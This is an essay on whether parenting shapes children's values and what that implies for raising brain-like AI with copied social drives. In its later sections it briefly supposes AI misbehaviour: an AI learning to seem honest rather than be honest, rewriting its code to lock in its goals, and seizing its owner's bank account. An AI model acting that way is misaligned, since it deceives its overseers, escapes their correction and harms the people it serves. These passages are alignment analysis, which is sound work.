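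DNA offers a more direct way to look for effects of parenting. Each parent passes on only half of their genes to a child. If the half that the child did not inherit still predicts how the child turns out, it probably works through what the parents do or the home they create, an effect researchers call genetic nurture. In 2018 Augustine Kong and colleagues tested this with genetic data from Iceland. The genes that parents had not passed on predicted their children's education about 30% as strongly as the genes they had passed on. Some of the association may instead reflect similarities between spouses or differences between regions. Parents' influence on schooling may also be a poor guide to their influence on values.

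Children's genes can also affect how their parents treat them. *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes a study of 316 families who had adopted young children. Birth mothers with low motivation tended to have toddlers who were less interested in other people, and adoptive parents were more hostile to such toddlers. Children of hostile parents behaved more disruptively with their peers.

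If parental hostility causes some of this disruptive behaviour, a twin study would count part of the effect as genetic, because identical twins would provoke similar reactions from their parents. But the effect would still depend on how the parents reacted. A more patient couple might raise the same withdrawn toddler without hostility, and the child might then get on better with other children.

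## Why would severe deprivation matter so much if ordinary parenting matters so little?

Months in a Romanian orphanage left many children with problems that lasted into their twenties. Yet twin and adoption studies suggest that growing up in one ordinary home rather than another explains only a small part of the differences between adults. Both findings can be true because these studies measure how much homes contribute to the differences between people. An experience can severely harm the few children who have it and still contribute very little to those differences.

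### A large harm can explain little variance

How much people differ is usually measured by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of a population scores d standard deviations lower than everyone else, the gap adds p(1 − p)d² to a variance that would otherwise be 1. Suppose that 1% of children suffer severe deprivation and end up two standard deviations lower in concern for others. An average child would fall to about the 2nd percentile, but the variance would rise by only 0.01 × 0.99 × 4, or about 0.04, so deprivation would account for about 4% of the variance. In a study that recruited no such families, the figure would be zero.

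| Share of children affected | How much lower they score (standard deviations) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 4% |
| 10% | 2 | 26% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 2% |

In the first three rows the harm to each affected child is the same, and only the number of affected children changes.

Something that every family provides, such as love, can't explain differences between people. Moore (2006) gives the example of snow at the North Pole. It is always cold enough to snow there, so only humidity explains why more snow falls on some days than on others, although without the cold there would be no snow at all.

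In *Heritability*, Steven Byrnes concludes that, within the range of fairly common middle-class parenting, most of what parents do has little effect on what their children are like as adults. The evidence doesn't cover extreme neglect or unusually skilful parenting. Byrnes suggests that a child whose adoptive father was a brilliant cognitive therapist might be much less prone to depression as an adult. Twin studies couldn't test this, because there are hardly any such fathers.

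The range of childhoods may have been especially narrow when researchers did much of this work. An article in The Psychologist argues that Western childhoods in the late twentieth century were probably more uniform than at any time before or since, because nearly all children went to similar state schools and watched the same television programmes. This is more convincing for schools and television than for parenting, since some parents were strict and others were not.

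### Good enough care

The variance calculation shows that severe deprivation can do great harm even if ordinary homes differ little in their effects. It doesn't explain why those effects differ so little. One explanation is that children need a certain amount of care, and care beyond that adds little.

Better care helps a child's development most when care is very poor, and makes almost no difference once care is good enough. Slightly better care would help children in an orphanage ward a great deal. Almost all the families in twin studies already provide good enough care, so a devoted couple and a distracted one get much the same result.

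Whitehurst (2018) calls the bend the "good-enough point" and argues that this model explains several puzzling findings, including that some apparently excellent preschool programmes bring no lasting advantage and that some children develop normally after a very impoverished start. The model explains the second finding less well, because such children should have been on the steep part of the curve. Either even their early surroundings were good enough, or good care later can make up for bad care early in life, as it seems to have done for the Czech twins.

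Sandra Scarr gave the most controversial version of this argument. In a 1992 paper based on her presidential address to the Society for Research in Child Development, she claimed that good enough parents have much the same effects on their children as exceptionally good ones. She thought it hardly mattered whether parents took a child to a museum or a ball game, because children with different genes make different use of whatever opportunities they have. She made an exception for violent, abusive and neglectful homes.

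In replies published in 1993, the psychologists Diana Baumrind and Jacquelyne Faye Jackson both objected that Scarr had not defined a "good enough" home, and that many children live in homes that fall short of it. Baumrind, known for her research on parenting styles, argued that even the average home was not good enough. Jackson was particularly concerned about what the theory implied for African American children, many of whom grew up in poverty, and for programmes meant to help them.

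The lack of a definition is a serious problem, because if we call a home inadequate only after the child has turned out badly, no evidence could count against Scarr. There may not be a single threshold to define. The London nurseries that Barbara Tizard studied were good enough for children to develop a normal IQ, but most of the children still living there at four and a half had no real attachment to anyone.

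Twin studies can't settle how many children fall short, either. Suppose Baumrind and Jackson were right that many do, and one child in ten ends up half a standard deviation less considerate as a result. This would account for only about 2% of the variance (last row of the table), which few twin studies could detect.

### Are adoptive homes too similar?

Adoption research contains its own version of the conflict. Studies that compare adopted children with children who were not adopted tend to find large benefits from a better home, while studies that compare adoptive families with one another find that it hardly matters which family a child joins. Mike Stoolmiller's *Implications of the restricted range of family environments for estimates of heritability* (1999) explains this by the narrow range of adoptive homes. He estimated that they cover only about the top half of all family environments,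 which would shrink the share of variance that homes seem to explain by a factor of 2 to 2.5. After correcting for this, he concluded that the shared home could account for as much as half of the variance in IQ. (This is a much stronger claim than the 50% increase that Collins and colleagues attribute to him.)

Stoolmiller's model depends on an inferred scale of family quality, and Loehlin and Horn questioned his approach in *Stoolmiller on restriction of range in adoption studies* (2000). Stoolmiller also had to rely mostly on indirect comparisons, such as between the spread of scores in adoption studies and the spread in test manuals.

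*The Environments of Adopted and Non-adopted Youth* (McGue, Keyes and colleagues, 2007) compared 409 adoptive and 208 non-adoptive families in Minnesota. Variance among the adoptive parents was 41% smaller for antisocial behaviour and addictions, and 18% smaller for social and economic position. But there was little sign that family relationships varied less in the adoptive families. Adjusting for the parents' smaller variance made no difference to how closely adoptive siblings resembled each other in delinquency, drug use or IQ.

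This is good evidence against a large correction within the ordinary range, but it isn't evidence about what happens below that range, because the non-adoptive families were volunteers too. Only 57% of those invited took part, and families that seriously neglect their children rarely volunteer for a five-hour visit to a university laboratory. Also, none of the three outcomes was a value, although delinquency is somewhat related to concern for others.

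### A year with a mentor

If differences in upbringing matter little once care is good enough, then giving ordinary children unusual companions should hardly change what they care about. Several experiments have tested this.

Kosse, Deckers and colleagues (2018), in *The Formation of Prosociality*, studied children aged about eight in Bonn and Cologne. All 590 families in the main experiment had a low income, a single parent, or no parent qualified to enter university, but they were otherwise ordinary. The researchers randomly chose 212 of the children for a mentoring programme. The mentors, mostly students, typically spent one afternoon a week with a child, cooking, visiting a zoo or just talking. The children who took part met their mentors about 23 times on average.

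Afterwards the children played three games in which they could keep tokens or give some to a child they would never meet. They exchanged the tokens they kept for toys, and the other children really received toys too. The researchers combined the results with the children's answers to questions about trust and their mothers' ratings of how considerate they were. Children chosen for mentoring scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the others, and still 0.22 higher two years after the programme ended. About a quarter of the chosen children never got a mentor, so the effect on those who did was larger, about 0.40.

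Trust is a belief rather than a value, but giving in the games also rose significantly. The mothers' ratings didn't rise significantly, perhaps because the children became more generous to strangers without becoming kinder at home, or because the ratings were too imprecise to show a change. Bias in those ratings can't explain the overall result, since the effect was clearer in the children's own behaviour and answers.

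Children gained more from mentoring if their mothers were less generous and trusting than average, or spent less time talking and playing with them. This fits the idea that extra care makes less difference as care improves. It also fits the idea that children imitate their mentors, because these children had more to learn from a generous one. Kosse and colleagues attribute about 40% of the benefit to the mentors' own character and 20% to the extra time in conversation and play. These figures are uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign children to more or less generous mentors.

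### Rich and poor pupils in one classroom

In 2007 the government of Delhi began requiring many private schools to reserve a fifth of their new places for children from poor households and teach them in the same classes as everyone else. Older year groups remained entirely rich. A few elite schools were exempt, and a few others complied a year late. Rao (*Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, 2019) used these differences to estimate how poor classmates affected more than 2,300 rich pupils at 17 schools.

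| What the rich pupils did | Without poor classmates | Estimated effect of poor classmates |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up two weekend afternoons to help a charity | 24% | +13 points |
| Share of 10 rupees given to a poor stranger | 27% | +12 points |
| Share of 10 rupees given to a rich stranger | 22% | +5 points |
| Took 5 rupees each, not 6 for themselves and 1 for the other child | 54% | +9 points (uncertain) |

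Some schools formed study groups in alphabetical order of first names, so chance largely determined which rich pupils worked with a poor one. Those who did gave about 11 points more to poor strangers and 9 points more to rich ones than rich pupils in the same classroom who didn't. Because they shared a classroom, the difference can't be explained by teachers talking more about sharing when poor pupils were present. The rich pupils also weren't copying their poor classmates, who gave away less than they did.

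The rats that had lived with another strain became more helpful only towards that strain. The Delhi pupils, however, also became more generous towards rich strangers, so familiarity with poor children cannot fully explain the change. Rao suggests that their ideas of fairness had changed, which is consistent with many more of them dividing the money exactly in half.

This result is the hardest to reconcile with the threshold model. The rich pupils came from families well above the 95th percentile for spending, and some had chauffeurs. They didn't lack care, yet changing who sat beside them made a clear difference. However, Rao tested them while they still shared classrooms with poor pupils, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts after they stop doing so.

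### Preschool and fairness

Cappelen, List and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, found weaker effects in a poor district near Chicago. Researchers randomly assigned children aged three and four to a full-day preschool, to a programme that paid their parents to learn to teach them at home, or to neither. More than two years after the programmes ended, 302 of the children divided coins and stickers.

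Neither programme made the children less selfish. When dividing coins with another child, they gave away about 42% on average, and the three groups hardly differed. The effects appeared only when a child was dividing stickers between two others. If one of them had won all the stickers on a coin toss, children who had been to preschool left about a third less inequality than the control group. When the choice was between giving two stickers to each child and giving six to one and one to the other, 57% of the children whose parents had taken the course chose the unequal split, which handed out more stickers in total, compared with 42% of the control group.

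Either effect could be due to chance, because the p-values were 0.057 and 0.03 among several comparisons. If both are real, two kinds of help for similar children led to different ideas of fairness, so the help did more than bring the children up to a common standard.

### Do the effects last?

None of these experiments has followed children's values into adulthood. The longest follow-up I know of for mentoring concerns honesty.

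In 2021 Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Fabian Kosse reported that, about four years after the German programme ended, mentored children were more honest when they could gain by lying about something only they had seen, though the children were still only about thirteen.

Byrnes argues in *Heritability* that such effects should fade, because by adulthood everybody has tried being dishonest or antisocial and has continued or stopped depending on how much they liked it. Upbringing should have a more lasting effect on things that people might otherwise never come across, such as an obscure hobby. The small decline over two years in Germany neither supports nor refutes this, because the children still lived with the same families and had not yet chosen their own way of life.

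### Three accounts

The threshold model is one of three ways to reconcile the evidence. Improvements might instead have a small effect at every level of care, or the same care might affect different children differently.

| Account | Explains well | Explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Few problems in adoptees who left Romanian institutions before six months; mostly normal development in kibbutzim | More generosity among rich pupils in Delhi |
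| Gradual effect | Gains from mentoring; differences between identical twins whose mother favours one | Almost no fully developed attachments in Bucharest institutions |
| Depends on the child | Kochanska's fearful and fearless toddlers; very different outcomes after similar deprivation | Attachment problems in nearly every child in those institutions |

A gradual effect could be consistent with twin studies. If half of all children had a mentor and this made them 0.27 standard deviations more generous, mentoring would account for less than 2% of the variance in generosity. Many influences of that size could exist without any one standing out in a twin study, although together they could explain no more than the modest share of variance attributed to the shared home.

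A gradual effect might be enough to explain the callousness of the Romanian adoptees. In the study by Wertz and colleagues, each standard deviation of extra affection was associated with 0.13 standard deviations more agreeableness. If affection in an orphanage were four standard deviations below that in an average home, the same slope would predict agreeableness about half a standard deviation lower. The longer-deprived adoptees in Britain scored a little under half a standard deviation higher on callousness. The comparison is rough, because agreeableness is not the opposite of callousness and nobody has measured affection in orphanages on the same scale. But it shows that the callousness can be explained without a sudden drop below some threshold, which is probably needed to explain the evidence on attachment.

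Under the third account, parenting could have large hidden effects, as with the father whose lectures on charity make one daughter generous and the other resentful. If inherited temperament decides how children react, identical twins will tend to react alike, so much of the effect would appear genetic in a simple twin study. Harris considered the idea that children experience the same treatment differently, but concluded that it could not justify the usual belief in parental influence. *Heritability* also cites a 2020 adoption study in which the effects of biological and adoptive parents on education added up, with no sign that either effect depended on the other.

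This account can explain almost any result unless researchers predict which children will react in which way. Kochanska made such a prediction, and it held up in several samples, but only for mothers. The account probably explains some of the variation between children, but not the whole conflict between the findings on severe deprivation and ordinary parenting.

The best explanation is that the effect of care differs by outcome. A child's ability to form an attachment seems to require a minimum of steady care and to improve little with more. Generosity and ideas of fairness seem to respond to the company a child keeps, even when the child has had plenty of care. These values may depend less on how much care a child gets than on how the people around the child behave.

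## Would an AI with humanlike drives need a humanlike childhood?

Some proposals to raise an AI like a child would have kind people bring up an ordinary AI with nothing humanlike built in. Others would have engineers copy human social drives into an AI before giving it an upbringing. Research on children mostly applies to the second kind of proposal, because every child studied had human drives to begin with.

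### Raising an ordinary AI kindly

*Raising good robots* (Rini, 2017) asks whether the methods parents use to teach morals to children, whose minds start out very unlike their own, would also work for robots. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already rejected this idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science fiction show in which a captain pries off the lever that makes a captured alien ship dematerialise, to use it on his own ship. This works in the show, but in reality the machinery the lever controlled would still be on the alien ship.

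Yudkowsky's argument starts with animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs a way to grow the fur, a way to sense cold, and a connection between them. Its genes therefore have to specify more than those of an animal that grows thick fur in any weather. Somebody who saw only the weather and the fur might still conclude that the cold alone made the fur thicker.

Children who become kind because their parents are kind must have something inside them that makes them respond to kindness with kindness, just as some animals have a built-in response to cold. Natural selection could have favoured this mechanism because returning favours often benefits whoever returns them. People overlook it because practically every child has it, whereas parents differ. An AI has no such mechanism unless its designers build it in. Without it, kind parenting would not make the AI kind, and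 an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would still want only that after a loving childhood.

Yudkowsky concludes that it would be easier to program an AI to be nice unconditionally than to program one that becomes nice if its parents are kind. This reasoning works for fur, since always growing fur takes simpler genes than growing it only in the cold, but it doesn't work for everything. Genes that let a child learn the neighbours' language are surely simpler than genes that specified English, vocabulary included. If kindness requires a lot of knowledge about people and what hurts them, building an AI that learns to be kind may be easier than programming in all that knowledge. Yudkowsky accepts that some information must come from outside, and he is still right that something inside the AI has to determine what it does with that information.

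Today's language models pick up a great deal of human behaviour from text, including kind behaviour, even though engineers build no humanlike social drives into them. But this too depends on how they are trained, because their basic training makes them produce whatever a person would probably have written next, whether cruel or kind. In July 2026 Byrnes argued that language models still owe most of their power to this sort of imitation. People, in his view, imitate others only when they want to. A boy takes up skateboarding because he admires the boys who skateboard, and ignores the hobbies of boys he dislikes. An AI that learned mainly from rewards, as Byrnes thinks the brain does, would have no automatic tendency to copy its parents.

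Some writers nevertheless apply ideas about upbringing to language models. *Alignment ideas inspired by human virtue development* compares their current training to an education at elite schools followed by a job in consulting or banking, which doesn't produce the healthiest people. The comparison may suggest useful ideas, but a model may not respond to its training as a student responds to school.

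### Why children learn not to steal

In an online conversation with Yudkowsky, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander said that a child whose parents punish her for taking a cookie could learn "don't steal" or just "don't get caught stealing". Most children acquire at least some real aversion to stealing, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't. Yudkowsky replied that humans are born with ready-made parts from which children can assemble an ordinary morality, and that an AI would not have these parts.

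Alexander suggested an explanation that needs no special mechanism. A five-year-old tries both "never steal" and "steal when you won't get caught", but she is too clumsy to avoid getting caught, so only "never steal" works. By the time she could get away with stealing, the rule has stuck.

Yudkowsky answered that the Soviet Union had tried to raise a new, selfless kind of person and had failed. He added that people solve a certain logic puzzle more easily when it involves catching a cheat than when it involves letters and numbers, which suggests an inborn talent for detecting cheats. Neither point weakens Alexander's explanation much. The Soviet failure shows that schools can't make children value just anything, but children could still learn to value not stealing. And people may do better on the puzzle about cheats only because it describes a familiar situation. One commenter tried the puzzle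 on text-davinci-003, an early language model with no evolved instincts. It failed the abstract version ten times out of ten, but got nine out of ten right when the puzzle was about keeping hands off hot stoves.

Kochanska's studies are better evidence against Alexander's explanation. Children whose mothers relied on force and threats showed less guilt and broke more rules, which we would not expect if punishment were the main source of conscience.

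Alexander then asked whether an engineer could give a network the same starting structure as a brain and the same experience as a child, and get the same morality. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obviously no. Engineers train an enormous network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts its connections to reduce its errors, whereas evolution worked on a compact set of instructions for wiring a brain. He estimated these instructions at 7.5 megabytes. (The genome holds about 750 megabytes, and he guessed that 90% of it does nothing and that a tenth of the rest wires the brain.)

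Alexander agreed that he had been confused, but several readers thought he had conceded too easily. They argued that if an engineer copied the instructions, it would not matter that evolution had found them by another method. They seem to be right. Yudkowsky had a good reason to doubt that anyone will build such an AI with current techniques, but no reason to think it would fail to learn what a child learns.

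### Copying the drives first

Byrnes hopes to make such copying possible. His *Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026) divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up more than 90% of the brain and starts out with no knowledge. The steering subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. According to Asterisk, it is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals and reward signals that shape what the rest of the brain learns.

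A brain-like AGI (an AI with general abilities like a person's) would also need something to supply its rewards, and programmers could write almost anything there. Byrnes proposes working out which circuits lead people to be compassionate and copying those, preferably without the ones for rage, spite and lust for power. He calls the result a social-instinct AGI and sums up the plan in a formula that he admits is oversimplified:

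*appropriate innate social instincts + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values*

He has focused on two drives. Sympathy Reward makes other people's pleasure pleasant and their suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward depends on how other people feel about you. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* illustrates it with a woman called Zoe. If Zoe is paying attention to you and seems to feel good, you feel good too, so you come to want her to like what you do. Later, even when Zoe isn't there, you may care how she or a cartoon hero would judge you.

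In notes from July 2026, Byrnes suggests that a powerful AI with the Sympathy Reward drive alone might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward could prevent this by leading the AI to take pride in being honest and respecting what people want.

Such pride can develop in two ways, which Byrnes illustrates with Bob, a man who becomes a proud wine expert. Bob may want to be a wine expert because his friends admire them. Or he may love wine, which leads him to admire people who know about it and then to want to be like them. Byrnes is wary of making an AI depend on the approval of people it admires, because it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would rather give it an inborn dislike of confusion, which he thinks is the source of his own scrupulous honesty, though he is still unsure how this works in people. If it can work in an AI, the AI's drives could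 partly replace the influence that good role models have on a child.

### Why childhood might hardly matter

Byrnes starts by assuming that designers should mostly forget about the AI's childhood. A brain-like AI would keep learning throughout its life and would retain whatever habits its drives rewarded. Parents can often shape how children behave at home, but once the children live in a distant city, they settle into whatever suits them there. Likewise, programmers could choose an AI's early surroundings, but not the real world it would end up in.

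Parents also have little control over what a child finds rewarding. A boy who enjoys defying his parents may have a pleasant defiant thought hundreds of times a day. His parents can't see these thoughts, and they can punish him by withholding dessert only once a day. Programmers would have more control because they could write an AI's drives themselves.

Byrnes bases this view partly on twin and adoption studies. He also mentions adults who slip back into their childhood roles when they visit their families, which suggests that people learn to behave differently around different people. But the studies cover only ordinary homes, and in one of them parents still influenced their children's political attitudes after the children had turned 30. The Romanian adoptees are even harder for his view to explain, since many were still overfriendly with strangers after about twenty years in caring families.

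### Why it might matter after all

Byrnes accepts that his starting assumption is too simple. People who grow up in very different cultures or religions end up with different ideas of a good life, and he cites feral children and Romanian orphanages as more extreme examples. The cultural differences are the best evidence, because hardly anyone measured the values of the feral children or the children in the orphanages.

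Byrnes suggests that with unlimited time and knowledge of many cultures, people might all settle into whichever culture suited them best, and childhood would again stop mattering. An AI may have less time than a person to reconsider its values. A man who joins a violent movement at 20 can regret it at 40, usually without having done worldwide damage in the meantime, but a powerful AI might do something irreversible soon after it began to act on its own.

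An AI might also find it easier than a person to change itself permanently, because code is easier to edit than a brain. Suppose that its early experience left it caring about its programmers but nobody else. Its drives might eventually have led it to care about other people as well, but it could rewrite itself before then to keep its existing goals. (This could also help, if it fixed its values while they were good.)

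These two reasons are stronger than the argument from orphanages, because they don't require childhood to have lasting effects on humans. Even if every neglected child recovered fully by age 30, an AI could do great damage at the equivalent of age 15.

### A family or a culture?

In 2017 David Jilk and three colleagues proposed installing humanlike social drives in an AI and then raising it in a loving human family. Because the AI would have these drives before its upbringing began, Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply. They also suggested that social drives may be essential for developing intelligence. That now looks doubtful, since language models have become very capable without such drives, although they learned from text by people who had them.

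Jilk later defended the plan in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*, on the grounds that people have thousands of years' experience raising children and none raising alien minds. He thinks we couldn't know such an AI's goals in advance, just as parents can't know what their children will want as adults. He also expects any AGI to be uncontrollable, so the upbringing would have to work the first time.

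One critic replied that a mind could be very close to human and still be deranged. People can usually stop a deranged person but might not be able to stop a deranged AI. Another critic asked why the AI would respond to its upbringing like a well-behaved child. Byrnes answered that somebody must first work out how human social instincts operate, in enough detail to program them. If that succeeded, he thinks raising the AI in a loving family would probably work, but he doubts that it would be necessary or practical.

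The AI researcher Jacob Cannell puts more weight on culture. In a comment on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he defends comparing AI to humans and expects AGI to need a long education, as people do. He uses "values" for long-term aims such as getting rich, saving the world or doing God's work, and regards these as almost entirely learned. He concludes that an AI that learned from human culture would have values somewhere in the human range, and that truly alien values would require an alien culture. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) similarly argues that culture and personal history mostly determine how a person's concepts fit together, while innate rewards help to make some concepts feel good and others bad.

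Byrnes objects that people can understand a culture's values without sharing them. Some psychopaths know what honour means and don't care about it. He adds that a culture's taking honesty for granted can't by itself make people honest, since everyone knows that lying is possible. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, boys with psychopathic tendencies understood other people but cared less about hurting them, which supports his point.

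Byrnes and Cannell disagree less than it seems, because both think that empathy depends partly on inborn circuitry. Byrnes asked Cannell about an AI whose only drives were curiosity and a reward whenever its owner's bank balance rose. Cannell agreed that this would be disastrous, because the AI, once capable enough, would take control of the account and have no further use for the owner. Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* proposes improving on the brain's mechanisms for empathy and love and testing the resulting AIs in simulated worlds. On either view, growing up in a human culture would not be enough without suitable drives.

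### From orphanages to AI

A white paper from the University of Rochester (2025) cites monkeys and orphans that grew up in isolation as a reason to teach AI to be socially aware. For an AI without social drives, this comparison has the weakness that Yudkowsky identified. For an AI with copied drives, the argument would have to go something like this:

1. Severe early deprivation changed what some children valued.
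2. A lack of social contact caused this change, not hunger, illness or anything else.
3. An AI with copies of human social drives would need social contact as children do.
4. Only something like a human childhood could provide that contact.
5. Therefore, such an AI would need something like a human childhood to develop humanlike values.

The evidence that deprivation changed children's values is modest. It consists mainly of parents' ratings, which suggest that a minority of the British adoptees became more callous. A change in some children doesn't show that humanlike values require a normal childhood, and no case shows what happens to a child without any social contact. Even the most callous adoptees had values within the human range, but a powerful AI with values in that range might still not care about people.

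A lack of contact probably caused most of the attachment problems. The evidence that it also caused callousness is weaker, because nobody has separated the effect of affection from the effects of everything else a foster family provides.

The weakest claim is that an AI with copied human drives would need what children need. Some of children's needs come from their bodies and the rest of their brains, not from their social drives. An AI can't go hungry or catch an infection, and programmers needn't copy the brain chemistry that helps close sensitive periods in animals. But a chick becomes harder to imprint partly because it has already learned to avoid strange objects, and an AI with a similar drive might narrow its attachments in the same way.

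An AI with humanlike drives would probably have other needs too. A drive to please people has no effect unless the AI can recognize people and tell whether they are pleased. Humans seem to learn this with the help of crude inborn responses to things like faces and voices. Byrnes worries that an AI could misjudge what counts as a person, and so become indifferent to some people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Experience with people might prevent such mistakes, but he currently leans towards having engineers find the AI's own concepts of human emotions and connect its rewards to them directly. If that worked, the AI would not have to learn the connection as a child does.

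An AI's needs could also be greater than a child's. Byrnes expects researchers to understand only some of the relevant circuits, perhaps a fifth, though these might account for most social behaviour. An AI with an incomplete set might need more guidance than a child, or be unable to benefit from it. In his notes from July 2026, he also leaves open whether people stay decent only if they have at least occasional contact with others who might catch them misbehaving. If so, an AI that inherited this weakness would need such contact throughout its life, however good its childhood.

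The human cases also don't show that an AI would need a childhood like ours. Kibbutz children slept apart from their parents, and the Czech twins spent years with hardly any company but each other, yet they still grew up able to love people. An AI could differ from a child much more than these children differed from one another, so it might do well with company that wouldn't help a baby, or badly with company that would.

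Even if the whole argument worked, it would show only what an AI needs to have humanlike values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), argues that an AI may not need humanlike values to be safe. Its motives could be quite unlike ours as long as they led it to behave safely whenever it had a chance to do something dangerous. He acknowledges that such an AI might still find a harmful plan that its scruples don't rule out.

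*On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) raises a more basic objection to copying drives. It argues that sophisticated agency requires a mortal system, which rules out computers whose knowledge can be copied easily and perfectly to other machines. If so, no childhood could make ordinary software really care about anyone. But software that only behaved as if it cared could still help or harm people.

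Although the argument from orphanages is weak, copied drives may still not be enough by themselves. Twin studies can't show that they would be, because all the twins grew up among people. Byrnes points out that if an AI were like a human in every respect, we could predict its values by looking at humans. Since it won't be, somebody will have to explain how drives and experience combine to produce human values, and he describes that explanation as a textbook nobody has written yet.

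## What would an AI's upbringing have to supply, and when?

Even if an AI with copied social drives didn't need a whole childhood, it would need some experience of people. A programmer can write a reward for other people's happiness, but the AI's concept of a person forms only as it learns, and nobody can predict how the AI will store it. Something in its upbringing therefore has to connect the reward to the concept.

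### Connecting a drive to people

Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (last revised in March 2025). Suppose Rita makes a remark about politics that implies you are stupid. It hurts, and Byrnes thinks the hurt depends on an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But your understanding of Rita, politics and insults is a learned pattern of activity in the cortex. Your genes can't have wired that pattern to the circuit, because they couldn't specify in advance which nerve cells would represent Rita. Learning alone can't make the connection either, because it needs a signal that marks when the connection is right.

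Crude inborn detectors could supply the signal. In Byrnes's sketch of how toddlers come to fear strangers, the brainstem reacts with fear by default to the sight, sound and smell of any adult. If a stranger stays to play and nothing bad happens, the fear fades and the cortex learns to predict safety when that person appears. At the next visit, this prediction overrides the default fear.

Sympathy is harder, because the circuit must also register what somebody else feels. Byrnes suggests that brains get this information almost by accident. Being punched in the stomach makes you cringe, and the thought of someone else being punched is similar enough to make you cringe faintly too. An inborn circuit could treat this faint cringe as a sign that another person is in pain and make helping them rewarding. It could also make their pain enjoyable, and Byrnes thinks that pleasure in a rival's misfortune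 uses the same reaction. These are sketches of how such circuits might work, not established neuroscience.

The echo of another person's pain should also tend to disappear. When you see somebody get punched in the stomach, your own stomach doesn't hurt, so ordinary learning should gradually teach you not to cringe. Byrnes suggests that the brain does not apply this correction in such cases. If engineers copied the sympathy circuit without this safeguard, an AI might become less sympathetic as it saw more suffering.

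### What the drive could attach to instead

Goslings have followed boots, and rats mostly helped only the strains they had lived with. An AI's drives could go wrong in similar ways.

An AI that grew up among other AIs might come to care about whatever exchanges messages with it a thousand times a second, and hardly notice people, who take minutes to reply. Jacob Cannell thinks an AI raised in a simulation with realistic humans would extend its concern for them to real people, since people easily see minds in animals and even in objects. Byrnes is less confident, because people treat some animals as companions and others as factory-farm stock. He thinks nobody can say in advance whether an AI raised among AIs would treat humans as friends, outsiders or things.

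If the inborn detector responded to any smiling face, the AI might attach its sympathy to avatars. It could then satisfy the drive by generating a billion happy cartoon characters. A detector that responded only to faces and voices would be too narrow for an AI that only ever read text. The drive would attach to nothing, however kindly people wrote to it.

To prevent these mistakes, an upbringing would have to include people in every form in which the AI will later meet them, along with convincing imitations. It would also have to include a reliable signal for telling the two apart, which kindness alone would not provide.

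### Which ingredients have evidence behind them?

Every child meets many possible ingredients of a good upbringing at once, so research on humans supports some much better than others.

| Ingredient | Evidence from children and other animals | Possible substitute for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Responsive carers who keep coming back | Strong for attachment, modest for concern for others | A few people who work with the AI for months |
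| Peers | Moderate: classmates affected generosity in Delhi, and young companions helped isolated monkeys recover | Other AIs, which it might then prefer to people |
| Dependence on others | Almost none, since every child is dependent | Tasks it can't finish without help |
| A body | None, since every child has one | Internal states that work like pain and pleasure |
| Real consequences for other people | Mostly anecdotes, such as Victor putting away a dead man's place setting when he saw the widow's distress | Simulated people, or low-stakes work with real ones |

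Dependence may matter less for attachment than it seems, since Harlow's infant monkeys formed little attachment to a wire surrogate mother that fed them. Similarly, an AI that relied on people for electricity might come to value the electricity but not the people.

The case for giving an AI a body rests on Byrnes's theory, not on evidence from children. If sympathy starts with reactivating one's own feelings, an AI that had never felt anything like pain would have no such feeling to reactivate. That is a reason to give it painlike internal states rather than a body. Giving such states to a system that might be conscious would raise serious ethical concerns.

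Even the best-supported ingredient may not transfer easily to an AI. If a carer's response to distress is what makes a child less callous, as the Bucharest results for boys suggest, an AI that never became distressed would give its carers nothing to respond to.

### Learning by watching

Byrnes suspects that people learn social behaviour mostly by watching others, and less by interacting with them. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who argues that adults in most cultures rarely teach children directly, and that when they do, it is mainly to control the children's behaviour. This view fits the finding that Tseltal infants understood greetings they had only overheard.

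If Byrnes is right, an AI could get much of its upbringing from videos. Programmers could label which people on screen deserve admiration and adjust how the AI feels about them, whereas a mother can only hope that her son admires her and not the most violent boy in his class. Byrnes doesn't know whether this approach would work, and he doubts that interaction can be left out entirely.

Harlow's caged monkeys could see and hear other monkeys but still didn't develop normal social behavior, which suggests that observing others isn't enough, at least for monkeys. They may have needed physical comfort, which an AI might not need.

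Video also suits some drives better than others. An AI could learn from it to sympathise with a character who has lost her dog, but Approval Reward needs somebody who feels something about the AI itself, and nobody in a recording does. An AI could learn from films that people despise liars, but it would never have faced somebody it had just lied to.

### Twenty years in a week

Byrnes prefers watching partly because live contact is slow. Computer chips switch about ten million times faster than nerve cells. Even if an AI were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running operations in parallel, it could think at 1,000 times human speed and get through twenty years of experience in 7.3 days. Byrnes stresses that the real speedup could be much lower or higher.

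People can't talk 1,000 times faster, however. If the upbringing included 2,000 hours of live contact, those hours alone would take 83 days. Ten attempts at getting the upbringing right would take about two and a half years, while a rival who skipped the contact would need ten weeks for the same number. By human standards, 2,000 hours is not much, since it amounts to five and a half hours a day for one year. Eighteen years of contact at that rate would take an AI about four years of conversation, day and night.

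Running copies of the AI in parallel could shorten this. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour, and programmers would then merge what the copies had learned. Byrnes expects this to teach the AI almost as much as ten conversations in a row. Ten copies could complete 2,000 hours in just over eight days, and a hundred copies could do it in 20 hours.

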